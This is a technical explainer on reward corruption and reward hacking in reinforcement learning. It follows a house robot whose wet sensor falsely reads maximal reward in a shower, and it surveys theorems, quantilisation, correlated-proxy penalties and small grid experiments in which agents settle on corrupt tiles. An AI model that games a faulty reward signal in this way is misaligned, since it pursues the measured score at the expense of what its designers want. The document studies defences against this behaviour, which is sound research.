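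A monitored MDP poses an easier problem than the shower does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes that the monitor either shows the true reward or hides it, and looks for the policy that is best in the worst case. If the robot's sensor went blank in the shower, the robot would know which reward was missing. It could then assume the worst, value the shower at 0 and bake cakes. But the wet sensor reads 1 instead of going blank, so the robot can't tell from the reading that the true reward is missing.

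### Safe states, few faults and an easy house

To get past the No Free Lunch theorem, designers must assume something about how the readings relate to the true rewards. Everitt and colleagues suggest limiting the number of corrupt states. The designers may have made some states safe, for example those where the robot is back in the laboratory and they have checked its sensor. At most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt, but the limit doesn't specify which ones.

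They also define an easy environment, which has three properties:

- the robot can get from any state to any other;
- in every state, it has an action that keeps it there;
- for every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ.

The last condition requires at least half of the risky states to be worth 0.5 or more, and at least a third to be worth two thirds or more. This rules out a house where the sensor in the only good room is stuck at 0, which would give no robot a reason to stay there. Everitt and colleagues accept that a real robot usually can't earn reward by staying in one place. They include the condition partly because it strengthens a negative result, since the difficulty of the house can't explain why an agent fails in an easy one.

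They then test two agents. Each starts with a prior probability for each possible world and updates it as readings come in. The observed-reward agent maximises expected observed reward. The true-reward agent maximises expected true reward and uses readings only as evidence, much as in value reinforcement learning. It would avoid the shower if it concluded that the reading there was probably false.

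Theorem 16 of the longer report shows that both agents can fail almost completely. For any number n of risky states, with q at least 2, there is a class of easy worlds in which each agent's long-run regret per step is 1 − 1/n, out of a maximum of 1. This regret is about 0.83 for six risky states and 0.99 for a hundred.

In the proof for six rooms, the robot can go from any room to any other in one step. The possible rewards are 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and at most two readings are false. Any safe rooms are worth only 1/6, so the robot gains nothing by retreating to them.

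| Room | Reading | True reward if all readings are correct | True reward if two readings are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Cellar | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| Study | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Bedroom | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Kitchen | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

After visiting every room, the true-reward agent settles in the one with the highest expected true reward, which is the shower if the agent mostly trusts its readings. If we swap the true rewards of the shower and the hall but choose a corruption function that keeps every reading the same, the agent still goes to the shower. Only two readings are false, and the house is still easy because it has the same six true rewards. But the agent earns 1/6 in the shower when it could earn 1 in the hall, a loss of 5/6 per step.

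Being more suspicious doesn't protect the agent. Suppose its prior makes it distrust perfect scores, so that it prefers the kitchen's 5/6. In another world with the same readings, the kitchen is worth 1/6 and the hall 1. If the agent prefers the room with the lowest reading, it loses 5/6 even if all the readings are correct. The proof only requires that, in some world, the prior makes the agent prefer one room to all the others once it has seen them all. Almost every prior does this, though some very uniform ones leave a tie. The proof doesn't need this condition for the observed-reward agent, which always goes to the one room that reads 1.

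The exchange requires two false readings, one too high and one too low, but the original shower story has only one. If at most one reading could be false, an easy house with a worthless shower would also need a room truly worth 1. That room's reading would be correct, so the shower could only tie with it. Theorem 16 therefore describes a somewhat different house from the original, in which the best room with a correct reading was worth only 0.8.

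### Good on average, but under whose prior?

One objection to Theorem 16 is that it concerns the worst world in a class, while the true-reward agent maximizes expected true reward under its own prior. Suppose the prior gives 99% to the world where all six readings are correct and 1% to the one where the shower and hall readings are false. The shower then has an expected true reward of about 0.99, against 0.83 for the kitchen and 0.18 for the hall. If the designers have good grounds for the 99%, the robot is right to choose the shower, and its loss in the other world is a reasonable risk.

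This objection is valid, but it relies entirely on the prior. In most Bayesian learning, a poor prior does only temporary harm because evidence gradually outweighs it. Here, both worlds give every reading the same probability, so the readings never change the odds. After a million visits, the robot's belief about the shower is still the 99 to 1 odds its designers built in.

The choice can depend on a number that designers would struggle to estimate. Suppose each room has a 1% chance of a fault that makes a worthless room read 1, and all other readings are correct. How the robot should treat a reading of 1 depends on how many sound rooms are truly worth 1:

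- If one sound room in ten is worth 1, the reading is correct with a probability of about 91%. The shower has an expected value of 0.91, and the robot prefers it to a kitchen worth 0.8.
- If one sound room in a thousand is worth 1, the reading is correct with a probability of only 9%, and the robot stays in the kitchen.

Both robots reason correctly from the same readings.

Readings can reveal a fault under a different assumption. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, while false readings appear as spikes. The designers supply a measure of distance, and the true rewards of two states can differ by no more than the distance between them. Two states conflict if their readings break this limit. If the shower reads 1 but the floor beside it and most of the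 bathroom read about 0.1, the shower conflicts with many states, and each of those states conflicts only with the shower. The algorithm starts by marking the state that conflicts most as corrupt and continues until no conflicts remain.

Assuming that the reward changes gradually would not be enough, because the mirror image of such a reward changes just as gradually. Mancuso and colleagues therefore also assume that every corrupt state conflicts with the sound states more than any sound state conflicts with the whole house. This second assumption rules out a mirror world where nearly all the readings are false but agree with one another.

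One experiment tested the method on a small grid where the true rewards ranged from 6 to 10, but the sensor reported 11 at two corners whose true reward was 6. A standard learning algorithm went to one of those corners and collected an average true reward of 48 per episode. With the detection method it collected 64, as much as when it was trained on the true rewards, but it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes. It also collected 64 on a second grid where the best route had to cross a corrupt state, a case that the method's guarantee does not cover.

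The experiment shows that reward readings alone can reveal the error when the assumptions hold, but the researchers designed the grid to satisfy them. A house robot may encounter real jumps in reward, such as between a clean table and the full bin next to it, and a fault that spreads gradually through a damp bathroom might not produce a spike.

### Limits on corruption over time

A separate field, corruption-robust reinforcement learning, has produced many guarantees against false rewards. Most assume a limit on how much corruption occurs over time, not on how many states it affects. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) began the field's work on multi-step tasks. It divides learning into episodes that each start afresh. Most episodes follow the same unknown rules, but an adversary can change the rewards and transitions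 at will in some of them. The learner doesn't know which episodes these are or how many there will be.

The method runs several learners in parallel, each on a smaller random sample of the episodes than the last. If the adversary corrupts 16 episodes, a learner that uses one episode in 16 will see about one corrupted episode. The better-protected learners then restrict the actions that the others may take. This doesn't help with the shower, because the false reading occurs in every episode, so even a smaller sample contains it.

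Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measure corruption more finely. Their total corruption, B, is the sum over rounds of the largest change the adversary makes at any state and action. In a world with a finite number of states, their algorithm has a regret of roughly √t + B after t rounds, without knowing B in advance. They measure regret on the uncorrupted rewards, as Everitt and colleagues do. The bound matches a known lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The earlier bound of Lykouris and colleagues is informative only when B is below √t.

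Suppose the house robot's sensor gets wet once, reads 1 in the shower for 500 rounds, and then dries out for good. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret after a million rounds is about 1,000 + 500, or 0.0015 per round. If the fault is permanent, it adds 1 to B in every round, even when the robot is elsewhere. B is then a million, and the bound exceeds the most the robot could lose.

More recent bounds have the same limitation. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) guarantees that regret per round shrinks to zero only if corruption per round does too. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, note that the best current bounds on regret grow in proportion to time if even one state is fully adversarial in every episode, as the shower nearly is.

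Another approach assumes a limit on the probability that any one reading is false. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) let an adversary corrupt rewards, where each reward has a fixed probability ε, below one half, of being replaced. Their algorithm keeps the past readings for each state and action and limits the influence of the extreme ones. If a tenth of the kitchen's readings were 1,000 and the rest were 0.8, the plain average would be about 101, but a suitably trimmed average would stay close to 0.8. They prove that an error of order √ε in the estimated values is unavoidable and that their method comes close to this limit.

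Their follow-up, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), matches the limit when only rewards are corrupted. It also allows for false reports of which state the agent has reached, a problem that Everitt and colleagues had left open. But every reading in the shower is 1, so there are no accurate readings for the algorithm to compare against, and it has nothing to trim.

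In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) study a simpler setting without states, in which each reward is a weighted sum of an action's features. The adversary sees the learner's action before corrupting the reward, and the learner knows the adversary's total corruption budget. If the shower were one of the actions, the fault would use up this budget only when the robot chose the shower. If the robot kept choosing it, the fault would soon exceed any budget that was small compared with the number of steps.

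Relying on such a budget could make things worse. If the designers told the robot that at most 1,000 readings could be completely false, and it had received a reward reading of 1 in the shower 10,000 times, it would conclude that at least 9,000 of those readings were correct. It would then take this as proof that the shower was good, even though the same sensor error had produced all 10,000 readings.

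| Source | What is limited | A permanent fault in one shower |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | the number of corrupt states | within the limit |
| Lykouris and colleagues | the number of corrupt episodes | corrupts every episode |
| Wei and colleagues | the total of the largest changes in each round | adds 1 in every round |
| Maity and Mitra | the chance that any one reading is false | makes every shower reading false |
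| Di and Gu | total corruption of the rewards received | adds 1 each time the robot chooses the shower |

A regret bound can hold under heavy corruption without limiting the loss of true reward. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of the form U + √(UB), where U depends on the size and difficulty of the task and grows only slowly with time. Even if B were as large as t, regret per step would shrink to zero. Regret measured in true reward can't shrink this way, because in the shower and kitchen pair every policy loses at least 0.4 per step in one of the worlds. Wei and colleagues point out that an earlier bound of a similar form used a different definition of regret. Schlisselberg and colleagues likewise distinguish bounds that compare the learner with the best policy for the original rewards from bounds that use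 the rewards after corruption, by which a robot that stands in the shower forever has no regret.

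## Cross-checking rewards and choosing at random

Everitt and colleagues follow their negative theorems with two positive results. In the first, the robot can learn the reward of one room while it is in another, so it can compare several reports about the shower. In the second, it has only its ordinary readings but picks at random among the rooms with high readings. Both results still assume that at most q states are corrupt, and each needs further assumptions of its own.

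### Learning about one room from another

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot therefore learns about the shower's reward only through a wet sensor, and nothing it observes in a dry room can contradict that reading. With decoupled feedback, a robot in state s instead receives a reward reading for a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. The reading is blank if s provides no information about s′. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every reading is blank except the one for the robot's current state.

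With decoupled feedback, a state is corrupt if the robot receives false reports while in it, whichever room the reports are about. Water in the sensor can corrupt a report about the kitchen as easily as one about the shower. In the dry hall, even a report about the shower is accurate. Everitt and colleagues consider this a natural assumption for sensor faults, which depend on where the robot is, not on what the report is about.

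Their smallest example has two states, here a cellar and a kitchen. Each is worth either 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary learner reads 0 in the cellar and 1 in the kitchen. A robot with decoupled feedback receives both numbers in either room, 0 for the cellar and 1 for the kitchen.

| True rewards (cellar, kitchen) | Corrupt rooms needed to explain the ordinary readings | Corrupt rooms needed to explain the decoupled readings |
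|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | none | none |
| 0, 0 | the kitchen | both |
| 1, 1 | the cellar | both |
| 1, 0 | both | both |

Since at most one room is corrupt, the ordinary learner can rule out only the last row, which leaves three possible reward functions. The robot with decoupled feedback can rule out every row except the first.

Two rooms are enough here only because their reports agree. If the robot hears in the shower that the shower is worth 1, and hears in the kitchen that the shower is worth 0, one of the reports must be false, but the robot can't tell which without a report from a third room.

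### How many reports are enough

Theorem 19 of the longer report gives a general condition. The robot can learn the true reward of every state if, for each state, at least one of the following holds:

- it can observe that state's reward from a safe state, where the designers have ruled out corruption;
- it can observe that state's reward from more than 2q states.

A single report from a safe state is correct by assumption. Without a safe state, the robot takes a majority vote. If q is 2 and five rooms provide reports about the shower, at most two are false. At least three give the true reward, so they outvote the false ones even if both false reports give the same number. With only four rooms, the vote could be tied at two each.

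The robot can sometimes manage with fewer reports. Suppose at most one room is corrupt, and the robot has heard about the kitchen's reward in the hall, the kitchen and the shower. If only the report from the shower differs, the shower is the corrupt room. The robot can then trust a single report from any other room. Everitt and colleagues mention that excluding corrupt states one by one in this way would allow a slightly weaker condition.

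The theorem guarantees that learning takes a finite expected time, but the bound in its proof is enormous because the robot in the proof wanders at random. The bound is 4D·|A|^(2D)·|S|³, where D is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart, using the best route. With a hundred rooms, four actions and D = 10, that comes to about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. A robot that can stay put could do much better. If every room provides reports about every other and at most one room is corrupt, the robot can wait in each of three rooms until it has heard about all hundred. This takes an average of about 520 steps in each of the three rooms.

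Once the robot knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary learning problem, for which there are algorithms whose regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of time. Its regret per step therefore shrinks to zero. Theorem 20 extends this result to the true-reward agent, the Bayesian agent from the last section, which minimises expected regret under its own prior. If this agent kept losing reward at a constant rate in some possible world, its expected regret would eventually exceed that of a robot that first learned the rewards and then used them, so it would not be minimising expected regret. The same agent could lose 5/6 per step in the six-room house, but it succeeds here with the same reasoning because it has better data.

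### Supervisors, stories and careful evaluation

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to three existing proposals for teaching an agent what people value.

| Method | What the robot learns from | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | the reward of its present state | only if no state is corrupt |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | the actions of a person who knows the true reward | often not |
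| Learning values from stories | news, novels and films that describe good and bad conduct | plausibly, with many reports for each state |
| Semi-supervised reinforcement learning | a person's occasional careful evaluation of a situation | plausibly, with one report from a safe state |

A supervisor's action mainly shows how the states within easy reach compare. If someone in the hall turns towards the kitchen rather than the bathroom, the robot can infer that the kitchen is worth at least as much as the bathroom, but it learns nothing about the attic. Few locations may provide information about any given state, and there can easily be fewer than 2q + 1 of them.

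Stories can describe any situation, and the robot can hear them almost anywhere. A corrupt state might still garble them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent finds a state where it hears only stories about its own greatness, though it would hear different stories elsewhere.

Careful evaluation suits the shower example best. A person in the kitchen, or in a laboratory with a dry sensor, can tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless. The robot can then compare this correct value with the sensor's reading of 1, without needing to understand the short circuit.

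The theorem requires more precision than these methods usually provide. Each report must either give the exact true reward or be blank, but a novel doesn't assign a numerical reward to a clean kitchen, and a supervisor's choice reveals only a ranking. A real robot would have to convert this evidence into numbers, which could introduce new errors. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

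### When the robot misreads a person's choice

Researchers disagreed about whether learning from human actions already solves the problem. Some argued that an agent that learns this way treats what it sees as evidence, so it has no incentive to corrupt it. Others thought it was as vulnerable as an ordinary reward-maximiser. Everitt and colleagues answer with a counterexample, which works as follows in the house.

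The robot can go to the kitchen or the shower by itself, or it can wait and let a person direct it. The person has a button for each room, but the robot doesn't know how reliable the buttons are. While the robot is in the kitchen, the buttons have no effect, so it learns nothing there about what the person wants. While it waits in the shower, its wet camera always shows the person pressing the shower button, and half the time the robot ends up in the kitchen.

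| | If the camera is right | If the camera is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Room the person prefers | shower | kitchen |
| Button the person presses | shower | kitchen |
| How often that button works | half the time | half the time |
| Button the robot sees | shower | shower |
| How often the robot moves to the kitchen | half the time | half the time |

The robot can't tell the two explanations apart by observing more, because both predict the same images and movements. If it considers a working camera more likely than a faulty one, it concludes that the person wants it in the shower, so it stays there. If the person actually prefers the kitchen, the robot's regret is the maximum possible.

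The robot makes this mistake even though it treats the person's actions only as evidence. All its evidence about the person's preference comes from one corrupt state, so the condition in Theorem 19 is not met. The robot could have learned the true preference in a kitchen that the designers had made safe, with working buttons. The counterexample also requires unreliable buttons whose failures happen to match the false image, whereas a wet sensor alone can mislead an ordinary learner. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that agents that learn from human actions may be less vulnerable to corruption, though not immune.

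### Errors that all the reports share

A majority vote works only if most of the reports are correct. Without a limit on corruption, the robot can't distinguish a house where every report is correct from one where every report is false in a consistent way. The No Free Lunch theorem therefore applies to decoupled feedback too.

Whether a limit is realistic depends on what causes the errors. Suppose each report about the shower has a 10% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, a majority of five reports is wrong less than 1% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 0.03% of the time. If all the reports come from one supervisor who has a 10% chance of misjudging the shower, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many rooms the robot visits. In the model, this one misjudgement could make every state corrupt.

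Visiting other rooms helps the robot if a short circuit corrupts only the reports it receives in one bathroom, but not if the program that scores every room has a bug. In the boat race, the scoring program would give the lagoon the same inflated score even if the agent asked from elsewhere on the course, because the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. The agent would need a judgement from someone who knew the purpose of the race. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations probably call for other assumptions.

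### Picking at random among the rooms that read high

Designers can't always provide reports from other rooms. An ordinary reward signal is usually much easier to build than a system that interprets stories or human behaviour. For a robot with only its own readings, Everitt and colleagues adapt an idea from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Taylor's 2016 paper proposed agents called quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the best one. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, illustrates the danger of maximising with an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

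The quantilising agent in the 2017 paper first explores until it has visited every state. It then lists the states whose reading is at least δ, picks one of them uniformly at random, and stays there. If the shower is one of many states on the list, the agent will probably pick a different one.

We can calculate the size of this advantage for an easy house, as defined in the last section, with n states, at most q of them corrupt and none known to be safe.

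1. Let k be the number of states with a reading of at least δ. In the worst case, q of them are corrupt and worth 0, while the rest are worth exactly δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is then δ(1 − q/k).
2. In an easy house, at most a share δ of the states are worth less than δ, so at least (1 − δ)n states are worth δ or more. If their readings are correct, k is at least (1 − δ)n. A fault could hide a good state by making it read low, but that would leave one fewer fault to inflate a bad state, and the final bound would still hold.
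3. The expected true reward is therefore at least δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)n)).
4. This expression is largest when δ = 1 − √(q/n), where it equals (1 − √(q/n))².

No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so the agent's long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold δ | Regret per step is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
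| 1 in 25 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For small shares, the bound is close to 2√(q/n), so designers who want to halve it must make corrupt states four times rarer.

In the six-room house of the last section, where two readings were false, the bound is 0.82, hardly better than the 0.83 that the Bayesian agents lost. But the quantilising agent loses less than the bound allows. With a threshold of 0.42, it picks among the study, the bedroom, the kitchen and the shower, whose true rewards average 0.54. The best room is worth 1, so the agent loses 0.46 per step.

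The bound describes an average over the agent's random choice. Each agent chooses only once, and one that picks the shower stays there for good. If each agent chose again at random every day, its results would be closer to the average, but it would spend some of its days in the shower.

Choosing at random helps because the sensor error affects the states a reward-maximising agent would choose. If the locations of corrupt states were unrelated to the agent's preferences, choosing at random would not help. Everitt and colleagues compare the idea to Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually fast but very slow on certain lists. Programmers can shuffle a list before sorting it so that no particular list is reliably slow to sort.

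### Why other kinds of randomness give less protection

Many ordinary learning algorithms sometimes act at random. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks any action at random. A soft-max agent can take any action, but favours those with higher estimates. Neither has the quantilising agent's protection, because both randomise over actions, and many actions can lead to the same false reading.

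Ten of the robot's eleven actions lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen. If ε is 0.1, the robot chooses at random on a tenth of its steps, and one in eleven of those choices takes it to the kitchen, so it spends less than 1% of its time there. Even if it always chose at random, it would spend only about 9% of its time in the kitchen. A soft-max agent chooses the kitchen action less than one time in eleven at any setting, because the shower actions have higher estimates.

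A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 or less counts the shower once, no matter how many actions lead to it. It chooses between two rooms with equal probability and loses 0.4 per step on average, while the other two agents lose at least 0.73.

### When good rooms are rare or the robot must keep moving

The quantilising bound depends on many states being good. In the hundred-state house from the first section, the 99 sound rooms were worth between 0 and 0.8, and only the shower was corrupt. For one fault in a hundred, the formula gives a threshold of 0.9. Only the shower reads that high, so the agent would go there every time. With a threshold of 0.7, it would choose among thirteen sound rooms and the shower, and earn about 0.70 per step on average, against a possible 0.8. To set the threshold correctly, the designers would need to know roughly how much true reward the house offers.

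The agent must also be able to stay where the reward is, but a real house robot earns its reward by moving between jobs. Picking at random from all the policies that earn a high observed reward might fail here, because there could be thousands of ways to walk into the shower and out again. The robot would then choose mostly among different routes to the same false reading.

Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the candidate policies to get their rewards from different states. A state's contribution to a policy is its reading multiplied by the share of time the policy spends there. For example, a policy that circles endlessly through four rooms with readings of 0, 1, 0 and 1 gets 0.25 per step from each of the second and fourth rooms. A set of states supports a policy at level δ if each state contributes at least δ divided by the number of states in the set, so these two rooms support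 the policy at level 0.5. The agent selects sets that don't overlap, picks one with probability proportional to its size, and follows the policy it supports. A policy that gets reward from many states is more likely to be chosen, and a single fault does it less harm.

The regret bound is now 1 − δ(1 − q/k), where k is the number of states in all the selected sets. If a robot spends nine steps walking for every step in a rewarding room, its rewards average at most 0.1 per step, so δ can't exceed 0.1. The bound is then at least 0.9 even if nothing is corrupt, so it guarantees very little. The figure is this high partly because the bound compares the robot with a policy that earns 1 at every step, which no robot could do in such a house.

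The general agent can also be built only for tiny problems, because it must first estimate the value of every policy that assigns a fixed action to each state. A problem with a hundred states and five actions has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ such policies. Everitt and colleagues present the definition as purely theoretical and leave a practical version to later research.

They expect the idea to work better in some of their other examples. Circling the lagoon in the boat race scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so an agent willing to give up 20% of its score could choose from many ways of winning.

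### Staying close to a trusted policy

Taylor's original proposal starts from a distribution of actions that the designers already consider reasonably safe, such as the behaviour of a careful human cleaner. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction, keeping the relative probabilities of the original distribution. If it samples from the top tenth, no action can be more than ten times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the original distribution, even if the designers never specified what counts as harm.

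This gives the house robot limited protection. If the cleaner enters the shower on one step in a thousand, a robot that samples from the top tenth will do so on at most one step in a hundred, but one that samples from the top thousandth might always be in the shower. According to *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Taylor also proved that this method gets the most measured utility possible for a given limit on how much more likely any action can become.

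Best-of-N sampling, a common method for language models, also picks from the top of a familiar distribution. A model generates N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If one answer in a hundred has a falsely perfect score, the method picks such an answer about 10% of the time when N is 10, but 63% of the time when N is 100. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies normally distributed errors in the score. The average error of the chosen answer then grows without limit as N increases. With a randomised selection rule, it levels off at σ_r²/σ, where σ_r is the spread of the errors and σ sets how random the choice is. But normal errors are milder than the shower's, because they rarely put a worthless option at the top.

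*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups such methods under limited optimisation. They rely on the intuition that an agent must optimise harder to find a way of cheating than to find the behaviour its designers want. This intuition doesn't fit the shower example well, since the robot can discover the false reward by scrubbing the tiles. The paper also describes a related method in which a trusted overseer scores the agent's plans in advance instead of rewarding their results. An overseer who didn't know about the sensor fault would probably still give standing in the shower a low score, because it doesn't look useful.

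### What a penalty for unusual behaviour guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the idea of a trusted policy into a method for training. They start from a base policy π₀ and assume that observed and true reward have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that π₀ visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. They call it reward hacking when a policy trained on the observed reward earns less true reward than π₀.

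Their method subtracts a penalty that grows as the new policy π spends its time more differently from π₀. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the ratio of π's share of time in each state and action to π₀'s share, averaged over the time spent by π, minus 1. If π stays permanently in a room where π₀ spends 1% of its time, χ² = 100 − 1 = 99.

Let J(π, R) be the average true reward of π and J(π, R̂) its average observed reward, with later steps discounted as usual. Let σ_R and σ_R̂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. The theorem is

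(J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [(J(π, R̂) − J(π₀, R̂)) / σ_R̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The proof rescales both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under π₀. Subtracting r times the true reward from the observed reward then leaves an error with variance 1 − r². A standard inequality shows that changing the policy can raise this error's average by at most the error's standard deviation times √χ². Any rise in observed reward beyond that amount must come with a rise in true reward.

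In the hundred-state house from the shower example, let π₀ be the random walk that visits every room equally often. Under π₀, the correlation is 0.91 and the true reward averages 0.40.

| What the robot does | Average reading | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the random walk | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in the shower | 1.00 | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| Stays in the best sound room | 0.80 | −0.63 | +0.40 |
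| Divides its time among the 25 rooms with the highest readings | 0.72 | +0.15 | +0.28 |

A robot that maximises the guarantee spreads its time over many rooms, much as a quantilising agent does. It won't stay in the shower permanently, since even the random walk has a better guarantee, and it won't settle in the best sound room, because the correlation doesn't show which reading is false. If the robot can divide its time freely, it gets the best guarantee by spending about 8% of its time in the shower. That is eight times as much as before, but its true reward still rises to about 0.65.

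If the trusted policy never enters the shower, however, the theorem covers only policies that also stay out, and χ² is infinite for any other. An exact penalty would keep the robot out of the shower, but also out of any useful room that the trusted policy had never visited. In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a neural network and cap the penalty to keep training stable, so the penalty no longer guarantees that the robot stays out.

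They also prove that using the guarantee doesn't always lead to an improvement. For any correlation between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy would increase both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee. A robot that maximised the guarantee would then keep to the trusted policy. This would avoid reward hacking as they define it, but the robot would perform badly if the trusted policy did.

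### Penalising actions and penalising time

Developers of language models commonly penalise differences in the probabilities of individual actions. When a model gives a single answer to a prompt, this is equivalent to penalising differences in where the policy spends its time. The two penalties are not equivalent for a robot that moves through a house, because a small change in one action can have lasting effects.

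Suppose a robot starts each 1,000-step day in the kitchen and, once in the shower, stays there until evening. Under the trusted policy, it has a 0.01% chance per step of leaving the kitchen for the shower, and spends about 5% of the day in the shower. Raising that chance to 1% per step, a change of only about one percentage point, increases the share to 90%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee that true reward won't fall below that of the trusted policy.

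One of their experiments closely resembles the shower example. A robot waters tomatoes in a small grid, but standing in a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes appear watered. The trusted policy earned a true reward of 5.86. Training on the observed reward alone resulted in a true reward of 2.35, compared with 6.24 with a penalty on actions and 9.17 with a chi-squared penalty on states and actions.

The experiment favoured the method in two ways. Laidlaw and colleagues made the trusted policy by training a robot on the true reward and adding 10% random actions, so it could already water tomatoes. They also reported the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but the designers of a house robot couldn't measure true reward directly. With a tenth of that strength, the robot earned only 0.60, less than with no penalty. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but it requires the correlation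 between observed and true reward, which designers would have to estimate from a sample of trustworthy evaluations.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the guarantee. They train the policy against the worst true reward compatible with the assumed correlation, mean and variance. For a robot that stays in the shower of the hundred-state house, their bound on the loss is 0.396, exactly what the robot would lose, compared with 0.411 under the earlier bound. But the correlation places no limit on the true reward of states that the trusted policy never visits, so they also restrict their guarantee to policies that stay within the states it does visit.

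### When no penalty is the right size

A penalty has to be strong enough to make the shower unattractive but weak enough to allow real improvements. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether such a strength exists in four small grid environments. They compared a safe starting policy, a policy trained on the observed reward, and one trained on the true reward, and looked for any penalty strength that would rank the true-reward policy highest.

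Often no penalty strength was suitable. In the version of the tomato problem tested, a suitable strength existed in three of ten training runs for one combination of policy type and penalty, and in none for the other three combinations. In an environment with rocks and diamonds, no suitable strength existed in any run. The good policy behaved so differently from the starting policy that a penalty large enough to prevent cheating also ruled out the improvement.

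This is consistent with the successful tomato experiment, because Opryshko and colleagues ranked only three finished policies, while training with a penalty can find a compromise that beats all three. Their starting policy had also learned in a version of the grid without the deceptive object. But the comparison shows that the method depends heavily on how close the trusted policy is to good behaviour.

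*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which surveys such methods, similarly notes that reducing the pressure to optimise doesn't repair an unreliable reward signal. For example, a robot that stays close to its old behaviour still relies on the wet sensor's readings.

Opryshko and colleagues propose that an agent check each new experience before learning from it. When a reward differs from what its reward model predicted, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It then scores the two policies using its current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it would produce the worse policy. A robot that had already learned to value housework would predict that learning from the shower's reading would make it clean less, so it would discard the reading.

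The method needs initial data without false rewards, so that the robot has sound values to judge by. It also needs to predict accurately what the robot's actions will lead to. In the tomato problem, it worked only when Opryshko and colleagues supplied a model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet.

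## Experiments with small learning agents

The tomato problem comes from a series of experiments that began in 2017, when researchers trained agents in small simulated worlds with faults like the one in the shower. The experimenter defines both the observed reward and the true reward, shows the agent only the observed one, and keeps the true one for scoring. The experimenter can therefore measure the gap between the two exactly, while the owner of a real house robot could only estimate it.

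### One false tile in a grid of 25

Everitt and colleagues tested their theory on a 5×5 grid of tiles. One, two or four of these are goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. One other tile is corrupt: its observed reward is 1, but its true reward is 0. Empty tiles give a reward of 0.1, and walking into a wall gives 0. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stays put. The world never resets, so an agent can stay on one tile indefinitely.

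The experiments compared three kinds of agent. The first used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run observed reward of each action in each state. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, but acted at random on 10% of its steps. The second made its estimates the same way but chose actions with a soft-max rule. The third was the quantilising agent from the last section, with a threshold of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

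With one goal tile, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.923 and a true reward of 0.0085. It stayed on the corrupt tile except when a random action moved it off. The result was almost identical in all 100 runs, and adding more goal tiles barely helped. The soft-max agent acted at random more often, so its observed reward was only about 0.67, but it crossed the goal tiles slightly more often.

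| Average true reward | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Soft-max | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
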